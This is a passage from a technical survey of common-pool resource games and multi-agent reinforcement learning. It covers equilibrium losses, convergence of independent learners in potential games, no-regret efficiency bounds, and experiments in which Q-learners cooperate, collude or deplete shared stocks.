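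The price of anarchy isn't useful here, because logarithms of small harvests are negative. We can instead measure the loss by how much every harvest under the best plan would have to shrink to leave users as badly off as they are at equilibrium. With *d* = 0.95, the reduction is about 10 per cent for two users and 42 per cent for five, which means harvests under the best plan are worth 1.12 and 1.73 times as much as at equilibrium. As *d* approaches 1, this ratio approaches (*n* + 1)²/(4*n*), exactly the loss in the appropriation game where agents choose only once. Patience alone therefore doesn't remove the loss in this equilibrium.

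### Why it matters that users watch the stock

In the fish war, users respond to the current stock, so they take part of whatever another user saves. With five users and *d* = 0.95, each takes 17 per cent of the stock. If one of them leaves enough fish to add one unit to the next round's stock, the other four take 68 per cent of that unit.

Amir and Nannerup show that the loss disappears if all users commit at the start to a list of amounts for every round. When one user holds back, the others can't respond by taking more, so that user keeps all the resulting regrowth. If it takes too much early on, only its own later harvests shrink. Each user's best plan is therefore also the best plan for the group. An assistant that must book all its use of a shared reserve in advance is in this position, while one that checks the reserve's level before each request is not.

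However, the result requires a stock that develops predictably, because committed users can't adjust if a bad season halves it. It also fails if users affect each other in some other way, such as through congestion or prices. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) showed for the same model that users who remember what others took, and not only what is left, can do better by threatening to retaliate.

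### Inefficiency and depletion

Two users in the fish war hold the stock at 0.31 forever. Each user loses the equivalent of a tenth of its harvest, but an observer who saw the stable stock might conclude that nothing was wrong. The stock never runs out in this model because regrowth becomes very fast as the stock gets small.

Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock without this protection, which multiplies by a fixed factor each round. With *d* = 0.95, a single owner takes 5 per cent of the stock per round, while two users together take nearly 10 per cent. If the remaining stock then grows by 8 per cent, the single owner's stock expands by 2.6 per cent per round, while the shared stock shrinks by 2.3 per cent and eventually vanishes. The growth rule can determine whether the same incentive problem leaves a stable but inefficient stock or destroys it.

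Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, found that agents who respond only to the current stock may underuse it rather than overuse it, yet their payoffs fall short of the best possible. In one example of underuse, the growth rule is the same, with *a* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.95, but the payoffs of two users equal their harvests. Whenever the stock is at least 0.6, the users leave 0.36 and split the rest, so the stock returns to 0.6. Below 0.6, each asks for everything and they split what there is.

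At a stock of 0.6, each user gets 0.12 per round, worth 2.4 in total after discounting. If one breaks the rule by taking more, the stock falls below 0.6 and the other takes what it can, so the rule-breaker gets at most about 0.54. A user that takes less gives up more than it gets back later. Neither has reason to deviate, so they hold the stock at 0.6, although 0.475 would be best, and together earn 4.8 instead of a possible 5.1. It is also an equilibrium for both to ask for everything at any stock, because each would take anything the other left. They then earn only 0.6 between them, however patient they are.

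Each user can usually harvest only up to some maximum rate. *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (Sorger, 1996) derives the exact condition under which it is an equilibrium for everyone to harvest at this rate until nothing is left. The condition holds if there are enough users, they are impatient enough, or the maximum rate is high enough. A user that slows down makes the stock last longer, but when the others are taking a lot, it gets little of what it saves.

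In one of Sorger's examples, three users share a logistic stock with *r* and *K* both equal to 1. Each can harvest at a rate of up to 0.5, discounts the future at 10 per cent per unit of time, and has a payoff equal to the square root of its harvest rate. If all three harvest at the maximum rate, they exhaust a full stock in about three quarters of a unit of time, and this is an equilibrium. The game also has infinitely many equilibria in which the stock settles at a positive level below 0.35, while the efficient level is 0.45. With only two users, Sorger's condition fails, and harvesting at the maximum rate until the stock is gone is no longer an equilibrium.

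Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, show that almost any path a stock could follow under a rule of motion without sudden jumps is an equilibrium of some game. They choose the game's payoffs to fit the path, and the agents may have to be very impatient, so the theorem doesn't show which paths are likely. But it does mean that we can't tell from the stock's path alone whether agents are playing an equilibrium.

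Depletion is weak evidence about incentives, because whether it serves a user's interests depends on how much that user values later rounds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users would preserve the scarce energy reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 but overdraw it with 0.90. The actual agents had no assigned discount factor. To show that depletion is an equilibrium, a researcher has to specify each agent's goals and how much it values later rounds, then check that no agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone. If an agent could have gained by taking less, it made a mistake by its own standards, and incentives alone don't explain the result.

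### Resources that can fail outright

Some resources fail suddenly rather than declining gradually. A server may run normally until it crashes, and its users then lose the work they had sent to it. The fragile common-pool game models this risk in a single round. *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes* (Hota and Sundaram, 2018) uses the game to study taxes on use, and *A Fragile multi-CPR Game* (Pelekis, Promponas and colleagues, 2021) extends it to several pools.

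Each user divides one unit of work or money between a safe option, which returns it unchanged, and the pool. The pool fails with a probability that depends on total use *X* and reaches 1 when *X* is 1. Suppose this probability is *X*², and each unit in the pool earns a profit of 1 if the pool survives and is lost if it fails. The expected profit per unit is (1 − *X*²) − *X*², or 1 − 2*X*². A user with *x* units in the pool stops adding more when this profit equals the expected loss that another unit would cause on the units it already has there, which is 4*xX*. With *n* identical users, the equilibrium probability of failure is

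*n*/(2*n* + 4)

A single user would accept a risk of 1 in 6, which is also the best level for a group. Two users raise the risk to 1 in 4, and ten raise it to 5 in 12. The ten gain a total of 0.11 over leaving everything in the safe option, when they could have gained 0.27, so the price of anarchy is about 2.5.

This game has only one equilibrium. Each user wants (1 − 2*X*²)/(4*X*) in the pool. This amount falls as total use *X* rises, so the users' amounts can add up to *X* at only one value of *X*. Pelekis and colleagues give the general condition that the expected return per unit must fall faster and faster as use increases. With a single equilibrium, better expectations about the others can't help as they can with a regrowing stock.

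Users who dislike losses are more careful. If each of the ten users weighs a loss twice as heavily as an equal gain, the risk of failure drops from 42 to 28 per cent. They would have to weigh losses four times as heavily as gains to bring it down to about 17 per cent.

Hota and Sundaram point out that the game is closely related to one in which users don't know how large a resource is and get nothing if they ask for more than there is. The probability of failure is then the probability that the resource is smaller than total demand. In the example above, the resource's average size is two thirds. If the users knew that its size was exactly two thirds, they would take that much in total and there would be no loss, because asking for more would make the pool fail and asking for less would waste profit.

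When users know only the probabilities of each resource size, the group should cut its use to 0.41. A group of ten cuts its use only to 0.65, because each user bears a small part of the added risk. A group of more than 16 uses more than it would if it knew the size. This fits the laboratory studies that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite, in which people over-extract more when they are unsure how much of a resource there is.

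## Where independent learning converges

The losses calculated so far arise at an equilibrium, but nothing yet guarantees that independent learners reach one. The standard guarantees of reinforcement learning cover a single agent in a fixed environment, where an action taken in a given situation always has the same chances of leading to each result. An agent that tries every action often enough can then learn what each is worth. If other agents are also learning, those chances change as they learn, which makes the environment non-stationary.

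In the earlier table with two assistants, aggressive use always earns A one unit more than restraint. But suppose A mostly tried restraint early on, when B was also restrained, and mostly tried aggression later, when B had become aggressive. A's recorded payoffs would then average near 3 for restraint and near 2 for aggression, so restraint would wrongly look better. The old records are out of date because B's behavior has changed. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about replay buffers, the stores of past experience from which many reinforcement learners train.

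Payoffs can also look steady while agents keep changing their behaviour, so steady payoffs don't show that learning has finished. In one of Garrido-Merchán's calculations, two agents learn rock-paper-scissors with a rule that raises the probability of moves that would have done well so far. At equilibrium, each agent plays every move a third of the time. After 2,000 rounds, the first agent's probability of playing rock has drifted from 0.40 to 0.14 and the pair is further from equilibrium than at the start, but the average payoff has stayed near zero.

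### No simple rule works in every game

Independent learners follow uncoupled rules, meaning that each agent adjusts its behaviour using its own payoffs and what it sees the others do, but not the others' payoffs. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game if it is deterministic, adjusts continuously and depends only on current behaviour, even when every game considered has exactly one equilibrium. No single agent has enough information to work out the equilibrium, although the agents together do.

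The same two researchers reached a more mixed result in 2006 for agents that act in separate rounds. According to Garrido-Merchán's summary, agents that remember only the last round can't always find an equilibrium in which each agent sticks to a single action, even when one exists, but agents that remember two rounds and experiment at random can. No finite memory, however, makes the probabilities of agents' actions converge to equilibrium in every game. Stronger guarantees for simple learners therefore require games with some special structure, which several models of a common pool have.

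### Learners climb the potential, not welfare

A potential game is one in which a single function of all choices, the potential, records every agent's gain from changing its own choice. The appropriation game with payoff *xᵢ*(1 − *X*) is such a game. Its potential is

*P* = Σ*xᵢ* − Σ*xᵢ*² − Σ*xᵢxⱼ*

where the last sum counts each pair of agents once. Welfare is

*W* = *X* − *X*²

If agent *i* uses slightly more, its own payoff and the potential both change at a rate of 1 − *X* − *xᵢ*, while welfare changes at a rate of 1 − 2*X*. The welfare rate is lower by *X* − *xᵢ*, the amount the other agents are using, because each of those units loses value when agent *i* adds to the congestion.

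If every agent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff, the steps together increase the potential *P*. Because *P* has only one peak, at *xᵢ* = 1/(*n* + 1), the agents reach the equilibrium from any starting point. The table shows this for ten agents that begin with very light use.

| Total use | Potential | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 | 0.363 | 0.250 |
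| 0.75 | 0.441 | 0.188 |
| 0.91 | 0.455 | 0.083 |

At first, learning helps the group because the pool is underused. The agents then increase their use past the best level without slowing down, and they finish with slightly less welfare than they had at the start. In the contribution game with a constant return, learning never helps the group. The potential in that game is −(1 − *k*/*n*)*C*, so it rises whenever total contributions *C* fall, even though welfare falls too.

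### Why step size matters

The argument holds only for small steps because all the agents adjust their use at the same time. Let each agent add *h*(1 − *X* − *xᵢ*) to its use in every round, where *h* is the step size. Each round then multiplies the distance between total use and its equilibrium level by 1 − *h*(*n* + 1). The distance shrinks only if *h* is below 2/(*n* + 1), so larger groups need smaller steps.

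An agent that moves directly to its best reply, the use that would be best if the others didn't change theirs, takes a step of size 1/2. Two agents that do this converge, because each round halves their distance from equilibrium. Three agents oscillate if the pool starts out idle: each takes half of it, so total use reaches 1.5 times capacity and each loses 0.25, then all three drop to zero and the cycle repeats. With ten agents, each round multiplies a small error by 4.5, and total use soon swings between zero and five times the pool's capacity. The 100 assistants that kept switching to the emptier server had the same problem.

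Any number of agents will converge if they take turns, because each agent's best reply raises its own payoff and therefore the potential. Agents that move at the same time can also converge if each goes only part of the way towards its best reply. Ten agents will converge if each goes less than about 36 per cent of the distance.

### Guarantees for pools whose state changes

Many shared resources have a state, such as the length of a queue or the level of a reserve. An agent using such a resource learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A Markov potential game has one function of all the agents' policies, and whenever a single agent changes its policy, this function changes by the same amount as that agent's discounted long-run payoff.

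*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proved that independent policy gradient converges in these games. Each agent shifts its policy a little in the direction that most increases its own long-run payoff, and these shifts again add up to one step uphill on the potential. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) changed the step so that agents don't learn more slowly in states they rarely visit.

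Natural policy gradient rescales the steps so that learning doesn't stall when an action has become rare. Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, as did Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*. In the table, the gap is the most any agent could gain by changing only its own policy, and *ε* is the gap a designer is willing to accept.

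| Result | What converges | Rounds needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | The gap in at least one round along the way | 1/*ε*², or 1/*ε*⁶ when agents learn from samples |
| Fox and colleagues | The policies themselves | No rate given |
| Ding and colleagues | The average gap over all rounds | 1/*ε*², or 1/*ε*⁵ samples with linear approximation |
| Sun and colleagues | The average gap over all rounds | 1/*ε*, after an initial phase |

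Except where the table mentions samples, these results assume that each agent knows exactly how its own payoff responds to its policy. The faster rate of Sun and colleagues also requires that the points where learning can come to rest are isolated from one another, and that each agent's best action stays better than its second best by a margin that doesn't vanish as learning goes on. In their test with randomly generated payoffs, that margin settled at a positive value, but they point out that someone could construct games in which it is zero.

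The constants can be huge. The bound of Leonardos and colleagues contains a factor of 1/(1 − *d*)⁵, where *d* is the discount factor, so raising *d* from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the factor 100,000 times larger. They also tested the method on eight agents that choose among four locations. An agent earns more at a location the more others are there, but if more than four gather in one place, everyone's earnings drop until the agents have spread out evenly. In all ten runs, the agents split four and four between the two best locations. No agent had reason to switch groups, because that would have lowered everyone's earnings, including its own.

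That experiment used a step size of 0.0001, thousands of times larger than the proof allows, and the method still converged. With a step size of 0.001, it no longer converged consistently. Fox and colleagues also warn that large steps can produce chaotic behaviour even in potential games without a changing state.

None of these results bounds the efficiency lost at the equilibrium the agents reach, and Leonardos and colleagues leave open the question of the price of anarchy in Markov potential games.

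### Why a changing stock may not fit

A game can have a potential in every state and still not be a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues give an example with two states, in which agent A receives 2 in one state and agent B receives 2 in the other, whatever they do. The state stays the same if their actions match and switches if they differ. Each agent does better in the state that rewards it, so in either state one agent gains from matching and the other from not matching. As a result, the game has no stable pair of deterministic policies, which every Markov potential game must have.

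The same researchers show that a potential for every state is sufficient if the agents' actions don't affect which state comes next. A network connection whose capacity depends only on the time of day meets this condition, but a stock that shrinks when agents harvest it does not. Their alternative condition allows actions to affect the next state but severely restricts the payoffs. It holds, for instance, if all agents always receive the same payoff.

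A shared stock can prevent a game from having a potential function, even with only two agents and two rounds. Suppose A and B share 10 units, and whatever they leave after the first round doubles before the second. A takes either nothing or 4 units in the first round, then a quarter of the stock in the second. B takes nothing in the first round, then either a quarter or half of the stock in the second. They begin with A taking nothing in the first round and B planning to take a quarter in the second, which gives each of them 5 units.

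- A switches to taking 4 units and gains 2.
- B switches to taking half and gains 3.
- A switches back and loses 2.
- B switches back and loses 5.

Both agents are now back to their original actions, so a potential would have to return to its original value. But its changes would have to add up to −2, so no potential exists. B's gain from taking more later depends on how much A left, whereas A's gain from taking more now doesn't depend on B's later share. Rescaling each agent's payoffs separately wouldn't create a potential either, because A's two payoff changes cancel out and B's don't.

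This small example does have a looser kind of potential, which shows only whether each change is a gain or a loss. Leonardos and colleagues extend their convergence result to games with such a potential if it is smooth enough, but they can't say how long convergence takes. Games like the fish war may therefore have well-understood equilibria but none of these guarantees that independent learners will find them.

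### A limit on the loss when play never settles

Another approach does not require convergence to an equilibrium. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned per round, on average, with the single fixed choice that was best in hindsight. Under no-regret learning, regret shrinks towards zero or below.

If all agents learn in this way, the record of their joint choices approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint choices under which no agent would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Every Nash equilibrium meets this definition, but so do some distributions in which agents miss obvious gains. For example, suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always make the same move, drawn at random. They tie every time, and neither would do better on average with a fixed move. Yet either could win a third of the rounds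 by playing paper whenever it was about to play rock.

Even so, the condition is strong enough to limit the group's loss in many games. Foster, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in Games*, give the argument in terms of smooth games, a concept from Roughgarden. Let *C*(*s*) be the total cost of an outcome *s*, and let *s*\* be the optimum. Imagine that each agent in turn switches to its part of the optimum while the others stay as they are in *s*, and add up the costs that the switching agents would have. The game is smooth with parameters *λ* and *μ* if, for every outcome *s*, this sum is at most

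*λC*(*s*\*) + *μC*(*s*)

An agent's part of the optimum is a fixed choice. An agent without regret therefore has an average cost no higher than if it had always made that choice. Adding this up over all agents and applying the smoothness condition in every round gives

average cost ≤ *λC*(*s*\*) + *μ* × average cost

If *μ* is below 1, the average cost is at most *λ*/(1 − *μ*) times the optimum. This bound holds even if the agents' behavior never converges.

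In congestion games with linear delays and a finite number of agents, the parameters are 5/3 and 1/3, so the limit is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. This is the same limit as for equilibria, because the inequality behind it holds for any numbers of users, not only those at equilibrium. With very many small agents, the parameters are 1 and 1/4, which gives 4/3 again.

Foster and colleagues also show how quickly the limit takes effect. One suitable learning rule is Hedge, which exponentially lowers the probability of choosing an option as the total cost it would have caused grows. Suppose ten agents with four options each use Hedge with a learning rate of 0.05, and no agent's cost in a round can exceed 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the agents' expected combined cost per round is on average at most 0.045 more than 2.7 times the optimum. Versions of the result cover agents that see only the cost of the option they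 chose, and groups in which new agents keep replacing old ones. Both conditions are likely on a service shared by anonymous assistants.

*On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) states the version for payoffs, in which the inequalities are reversed. This version can be applied to the appropriation game, where each of the ten agents uses 0.05 at the optimum. Let *X* be total use and *W* be welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs. If each agent in turn had used 0.05 while the others kept their use unchanged, the ten payoffs would have added up to 0.475 − 0.45*X*. This sum exceeds 0.02375 + *W*/2 by (*X* − 0.95)²/2, so it is never smaller. The average welfare of agents without regret is therefore at least 0.02375 plus half of that average, which means it is at least 0.0475. The optimum is 0.25, so they lose at most a factor of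 about 5.3. This guarantee does not require the agents to converge, but it is weaker than the factor of about 3 at the equilibrium.

Anagnostides and Sandholm also found that efficiency can make equilibria easier to learn. If the smoothness limit approaches 1 fast enough as a game grows, certain no-regret methods, which correct each step using the previous one, bring almost all agents close to their best replies. Ordinary no-regret methods can fail to do this even when the limit is exactly 1.

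The smoothness argument applies only to a game that repeats unchanged. Garrido-Merchán lists finding an equivalent for games with a changing state as an open problem, so a shared stock that depletes also lacks this guarantee.

### Which equilibrium learners reach

When a game has several equilibria, the loss depends on which one the agents converge to. Suppose two agents have 3 units each. Contributing costs 2 units, and if both contribute, each receives 3. They end with 4 each if both contribute and 3 each if neither does, while a lone contributor ends with 1. Both contributing and neither contributing are equilibria. Game theorists call this game the stag hunt.

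An agent gains from contributing only if the other agent is more than two thirds likely to do the same. Two gradual learners that both start out contributing 70 per cent of the time move towards always contributing, but if they start at 60 per cent, they move towards never contributing. A group that begins with an even mix therefore ends up at the worse equilibrium, where no one contributes.

Noise in agents' choices also biases them against cooperation. Garrido-Merchán considers agents that revise their choices one at a time. They usually pick the better option, and the more they would lose by picking the worse one, the less likely they are to pick it. With a lot of noise, both agents contribute 26 per cent of the time and neither does 43 per cent of the time. With less noise, the figures are 12 and 85 per cent, and with very little, the agents spend more than 99.99 per cent of the time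 with neither contributing. Mistakes break up cooperation more often than they start it because an agent loses 1 if it mistakenly stops when both are contributing, but 2 if it mistakenly contributes when neither is.

More training doesn't correct this bias, because the bias comes from the payoffs and the way the agents explore. When the noise is low, the agents in this model spend most of their time where the potential is highest. If all *n* agents have to contribute, the potential is higher when everyone contributes than when nobody does only if the benefit to each agent is more than *n* times the cost of contributing. With a cost of 2, everyone is better off if all contribute as soon as the benefit to each exceeds 2, but the potential is higher there only if the benefit exceeds 4 for two agents, or 20 for ten.

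Noise can also help agents reach efficient outcomes. In the earlier game where two of four agents must contribute to avert a disaster, the potential is equally high when nobody contributes and when exactly two agents do. There are six possible pairs of contributors and only one way for nobody to contribute, so agents whose choices are only slightly noisy spend about six sevenths of their time at an efficient outcome.

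Gradual learners do worse in this game if they all start alike. An agent that contributes gives up half of what safety is worth to it, so contributing is worthwhile only if the chance that exactly one of the other three contributes is above 1/2. When all agents contribute with the same probability, that chance is never more than 4/9, so they all drift towards contributing nothing. If two of them start with a 90 per cent chance of contributing and the others with 5 per cent, the first two become steady contributors and the group is safe. A designer could therefore improve the outcome just by giving the agents different starting probabilities. In games like the stag hunt, Garrido-Merchán points to optimistic starting estimates and to leniency, where an agent partly ignores bad results that may come from its partner's exploration.

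### Typical outcomes

Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, tested how often learners reach a bad equilibrium, which worst-case ratios don't measure. They used 18,000 random problems with two to six agents and up to nine resources. Each agent picks a resource, and the group receives the value of every resource that at least one agent has picked. The agents take turns choosing their best reply until none can gain by switching. In theory, they could end up with only half of the optimal value, a price of anarchy of 2.

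On average they reached 98.5 per cent of the optimum, and every run reached more than half. In the 9,647 problems whose equilibria differed in value, best replies averaged 97.2 per cent, compared with 96.5 per cent for an equilibrium picked at random. This difference is small but statistically clear. Wesley and Brown then hid some agents' choices from others, which produced about 270,000 problems. In about 4 per cent of these, the worst result was half of the optimum or less, and some had no equilibrium, so the agents could keep changing their choices indefinitely.

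These results depend on each agent's payoff being the value it adds to the group's total. Welfare is then the potential function, so an agent that can see the others' choices never lowers welfare by improving its own payoff. In the appropriation game, payoffs are not aligned with welfare in this way and there is only one equilibrium, so learners that converge always end up with the worst-case loss.

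## What trained reinforcement learners do in experiments

Learners whose behavior never settles can do better or worse than the equilibrium. In some experiments, independent learners keep contributing in games where a self-interested agent should contribute nothing. In others, they deplete a shared resource that a single learner would have preserved. The outcome depends partly on the game and partly on details of how the agents learn.

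### Q-learners that keep returning to cooperation

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate *Q* of the long-run value of each action. After it takes action *a* and receives a reward *r*, it changes the estimate for that action to

*Q*(*a*) + *α*[*r* + *d* × max *Q* − *Q*(*a*)]

where max *Q* is the highest of its current estimates, *d* is the discount factor and *α* is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With a high learning rate, new rewards quickly replace old experience. The estimates for all other actions stay as they are. In most rounds the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but in some share of rounds, called the exploration rate, it picks an action at random.

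Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, paired two such agents in a contribution game. Each agent has 2 dollars to contribute or keep, and the pool's multiplier, earlier called *k*, is now *g* and lies between 1 and 2. If *g* is 1.8, each agent gets 3.60 when both contribute and 2 when both keep their money. If only one contributes, it gets 1.80 and the other gets 3.80. Keeping the money earns 0.20 more whatever the other agent does. Yet when *g* was this high, the simulated agents contributed most of the time.

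The table shows one cycle for agents A and B, with illustrative starting estimates. The learning rate is 0.05, as in the simulations. The discount factor is 0, so each estimate is a running average of past payoffs.

| Round | A: contribute | A: keep | B: contribute | B: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.49 | 3.48 | 3.49 | 3.46 |
| A explores and keeps, B contributes | 3.49 | 3.50 | 3.41 | 3.46 |
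| Both keep | 3.49 | 3.42 | 3.41 | 3.39 |
| Both contribute | 3.50 | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.39 |

A's random move earns 3.80, which lifts its estimate for keeping above its estimate for contributing. B contributes alone in that round and gets only 1.80, so its estimate for contributing drops. Both agents therefore keep their money in the next round. They earn 2 each, and their estimates for keeping fall sharply. Their estimates for contributing don't change, because neither agent contributed in that round, and these estimates still mostly reflect rounds in which both did. Contributing now has the higher estimate for both agents, so they go back to it.

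Neither agent can retaliate against a particular move, because each stores only two numbers and has no record of what the other did. The agents switch at nearly the same time because each one's payoff depends on what both do, an effect that Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. The coupling depends on the same mistake as in the earlier example of two assistants, where out-of-date records made restraint look better than it was, but here the mistake benefits both agents.

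### How the payoffs and exploration decide the outcome

A larger *g* favours cooperation because it reduces what an agent gains at first by no longer contributing and increases what it loses once the other agent stops too. When *g* is 1.8, the agent first gains 0.20 a round, then ends up 1.60 below the cooperative payoff. When *g* is 1.1, it first gains 0.90 and later ends up only 0.20 below, so its estimate for keeping rises quickly and falls slowly.

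For two agents that start with the same estimates, the cycle can persist only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*)

At *g* = 1.8 this limit is 67 per cent, while researchers usually set exploration to 10 per cent or less. Exploration of 10 per cent is below the limit only if *g* is above about 1.1. At that exploration rate, the theory predicts that agents will prefer contributing about 86 per cent of the time at *g* = 1.2 and 99 per cent at *g* = 1.8. Even below the limit, some starting estimates lead both agents to keep their money permanently. The simulations began with very high estimates for both actions.

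The discount factor doesn't appear in the limit, so agents can cooperate in this way without any concern for later rounds, provided they learn about the two actions at different speeds. If each agent could also work out what the action it didn't take would have earned, and updated both estimates after every round, keeping would come out 0.20 ahead every time and both agents would settle on it. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such learners find the dominant action, the one that is best whatever the others do, in any game where every agent has one. With *g* at 1.8, the extra information would therefore lower welfare from about 7 dollars a round to about 4.

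### When the cooperating agents are sellers

Banchio and Mantegazza also give a similar example with two competing sellers. Each has no costs and charges either 0.50 or 2, and total units sold equal 3 minus the lower price. If both charge 2, each earns 1. If both charge 0.50, each earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.50, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing, so the low price is the better choice whatever the other seller charges. Q-learners that update only the estimate for the price they charged can still stay at the high price, while those that update both estimates end up at the low one.

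The high price raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.75 but reduces their customers' surplus, the value of what they buy minus what they pay, by 2.625. The agents' cooperation therefore leaves sellers and customers as a whole worse off. The cooperation may also be hard for a competition authority to prosecute, because the sellers have neither agreed on a price nor threatened to punish undercutting.

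### Learners that observe one another

Agents that can observe others have another reason to cooperate, because their actions affect the situation they will face next. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid. Each agent plays a contribution game with its four neighbours and observes whether more than half, half or fewer than half of them contribute. Contributing costs 1, and with five players an agent loses by contributing in any single round if the pool's multiplier *k* is below 5.

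Contributions nevertheless appeared once *k* passed 3.29. The threshold was 4.59 when agents copied more successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards. Suppose *k* is 3.3 and only one of an agent's neighbours contributes. The agent earns 0.32 if it contributes and 0.66 if it doesn't. But it earns nothing if everyone around it stops contributing, so an agent that values later rounds will sometimes contribute to avoid that. Contributors among the learning agents ended up scattered across the grid, whereas those among the imitators survived by forming clusters. When agents could also sit out the game for a fixed income, contributions appeared once *k* passed 2.02.

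*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) studies two Q-learners that remember both agents' last moves. It covers 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with 100 games of a million rounds for each. On its payoff scale, mutual defection is worth 0, defecting against a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation is worth *m*, and a lone cooperator loses *s*.

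To locate the boundary between cooperation and defection, Schaefer compares two simple strategies. One always defects, and the other cooperates until its partner defects and then never cooperates again. The second strategy does better if the chance that the partner also follows it is above

(1 − *d*)*s* / (*m* − (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)*s*)

With *m* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.9, this tipping point is 12.5 per cent if a lone cooperator loses 1, and about 42 per cent if it loses 5. Schaefer's boundary for *d* = 0.9 corresponds to a tipping point of about 31 per cent, leaving aside a correction for the learning rate and exploration. Learners would therefore tend to cooperate when the loss is 1 and defect when it is 5, though cooperation is an equilibrium in both games. A large loss from cooperating alone can thus prevent cooperation between patient agents.

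Learners with memory do develop something like retaliation. Many of the cooperating pairs in Schaefer learned to respond to a defection with one round of mutual defection and then resume cooperating. Others always cooperated, or alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Across 24 laboratory versions of the game, the learners' cooperation rates correlated with people's, with a coefficient above 0.8. Schaefer fitted the boundary to simulations rather than deriving it from the learning rule. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies the same problem theoretically by analysing the points where the learners' expected changes are zero.

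### Why other learners defect

In Zheng and colleagues' grid experiment, cooperation emerged only when agents had a low learning rate and a high discount factor. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) found the same pattern when agents' reputations also affected learning. After a few bad rounds, an agent with a high learning rate loses what it had learned about the payoff from cooperating. An agent with a low discount factor gives little weight to the future benefit of keeping its neighbours cooperative. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), cooperation was negligible at every neighbourhood size when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower.

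Cooperation doesn't always require patience, though. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes two-player experiments in which short-sighted agents with low learning rates still cooperated at a moderate level. This is consistent with spontaneous coupling, which doesn't depend on the discount factor.

A low learning rate isn't always best either. Agents that observe many neighbours rarely encounter each situation, and *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* found that such agents cooperated more when they learned faster. In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used a learning rate of 0.75, some cooperation survived even when the temptation to defect was strong.

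The effect of exploration varies most from game to game. More exploration ends the cycles between two memoryless agents, because they learn what keeping is worth. But in *Trust or Check?* (2026), where users decide whether to monitor the creators of AI systems, raising exploration from 1 to 10 per cent made the creators' cooperation more robust, and 56 per cent of them cooperated even when monitoring was expensive. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) also found a benefit, in games where the agents' actions change the environment. The fact that less exploration helps in a two-player dilemma is therefore not enough reason to reduce it in a shared system.

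### Twelve agents in an orchard

Small games leave out how a stock recovers and where agents are. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) added both in a simulation that later researchers have built on. Twelve agents move around a grid and earn a reward for each apple they collect. An apple regrows only if others remain within two squares. The chance of regrowth per step is 1 per cent with one or two apples nearby, 5 per cent with three or four, and 10 per cent with more. If agents strip an area, nothing grows there until the simulation resets, which happens every 1,000 steps.

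Each agent sees only the part of the grid around it. It can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam that removes any agent in its path for 25 steps. Firing the beam, called tagging, brings no direct reward or penalty but takes time the agent could have spent collecting apples. The agents are deep Q-learners, meaning a neural network estimates each action's value from what the agent sees. They learn independently, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and their exploration rate falls from 100 to 10 per cent during training. The convergence theorems for Markov potential games don't cover this setting, where harvesting changes the stock.

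Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures, because an individual agent's rewards reveal little about the state of the group:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect apples, which is later if the stock lasts longer.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 if all agents collect the same amount.
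- Peace is the average number of agents that are not in a time-out.

An agent alone on a map learned to harvest sustainably. With twelve agents, training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, the agents moved almost at random and then gradually learned to seek out dense patches of apples. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group collected nearly as many as at any later point in training. The agents also stopped tagging each other because it didn't benefit them.

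The agents then became good enough at harvesting to destroy the stock. From about episode 900, sustainability and efficiency fell steeply. At the worst point, the orchard was bare roughly halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as when it had acted at random, leaving every agent worse off.

The recovery began around episode 1,500, when agents learned to tag rivals competing for the last apples. They gradually began tagging when apples were more plentiful too. Since tagged agents can't harvest, fewer agents were active at once and the trees could recover. Efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, while peace declined. When the researchers disabled tagging, agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. Independent Q-learners in the Kant-Q study did even worse, emptying a simulated fishery in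 the first month.

### Exclusion and inequality

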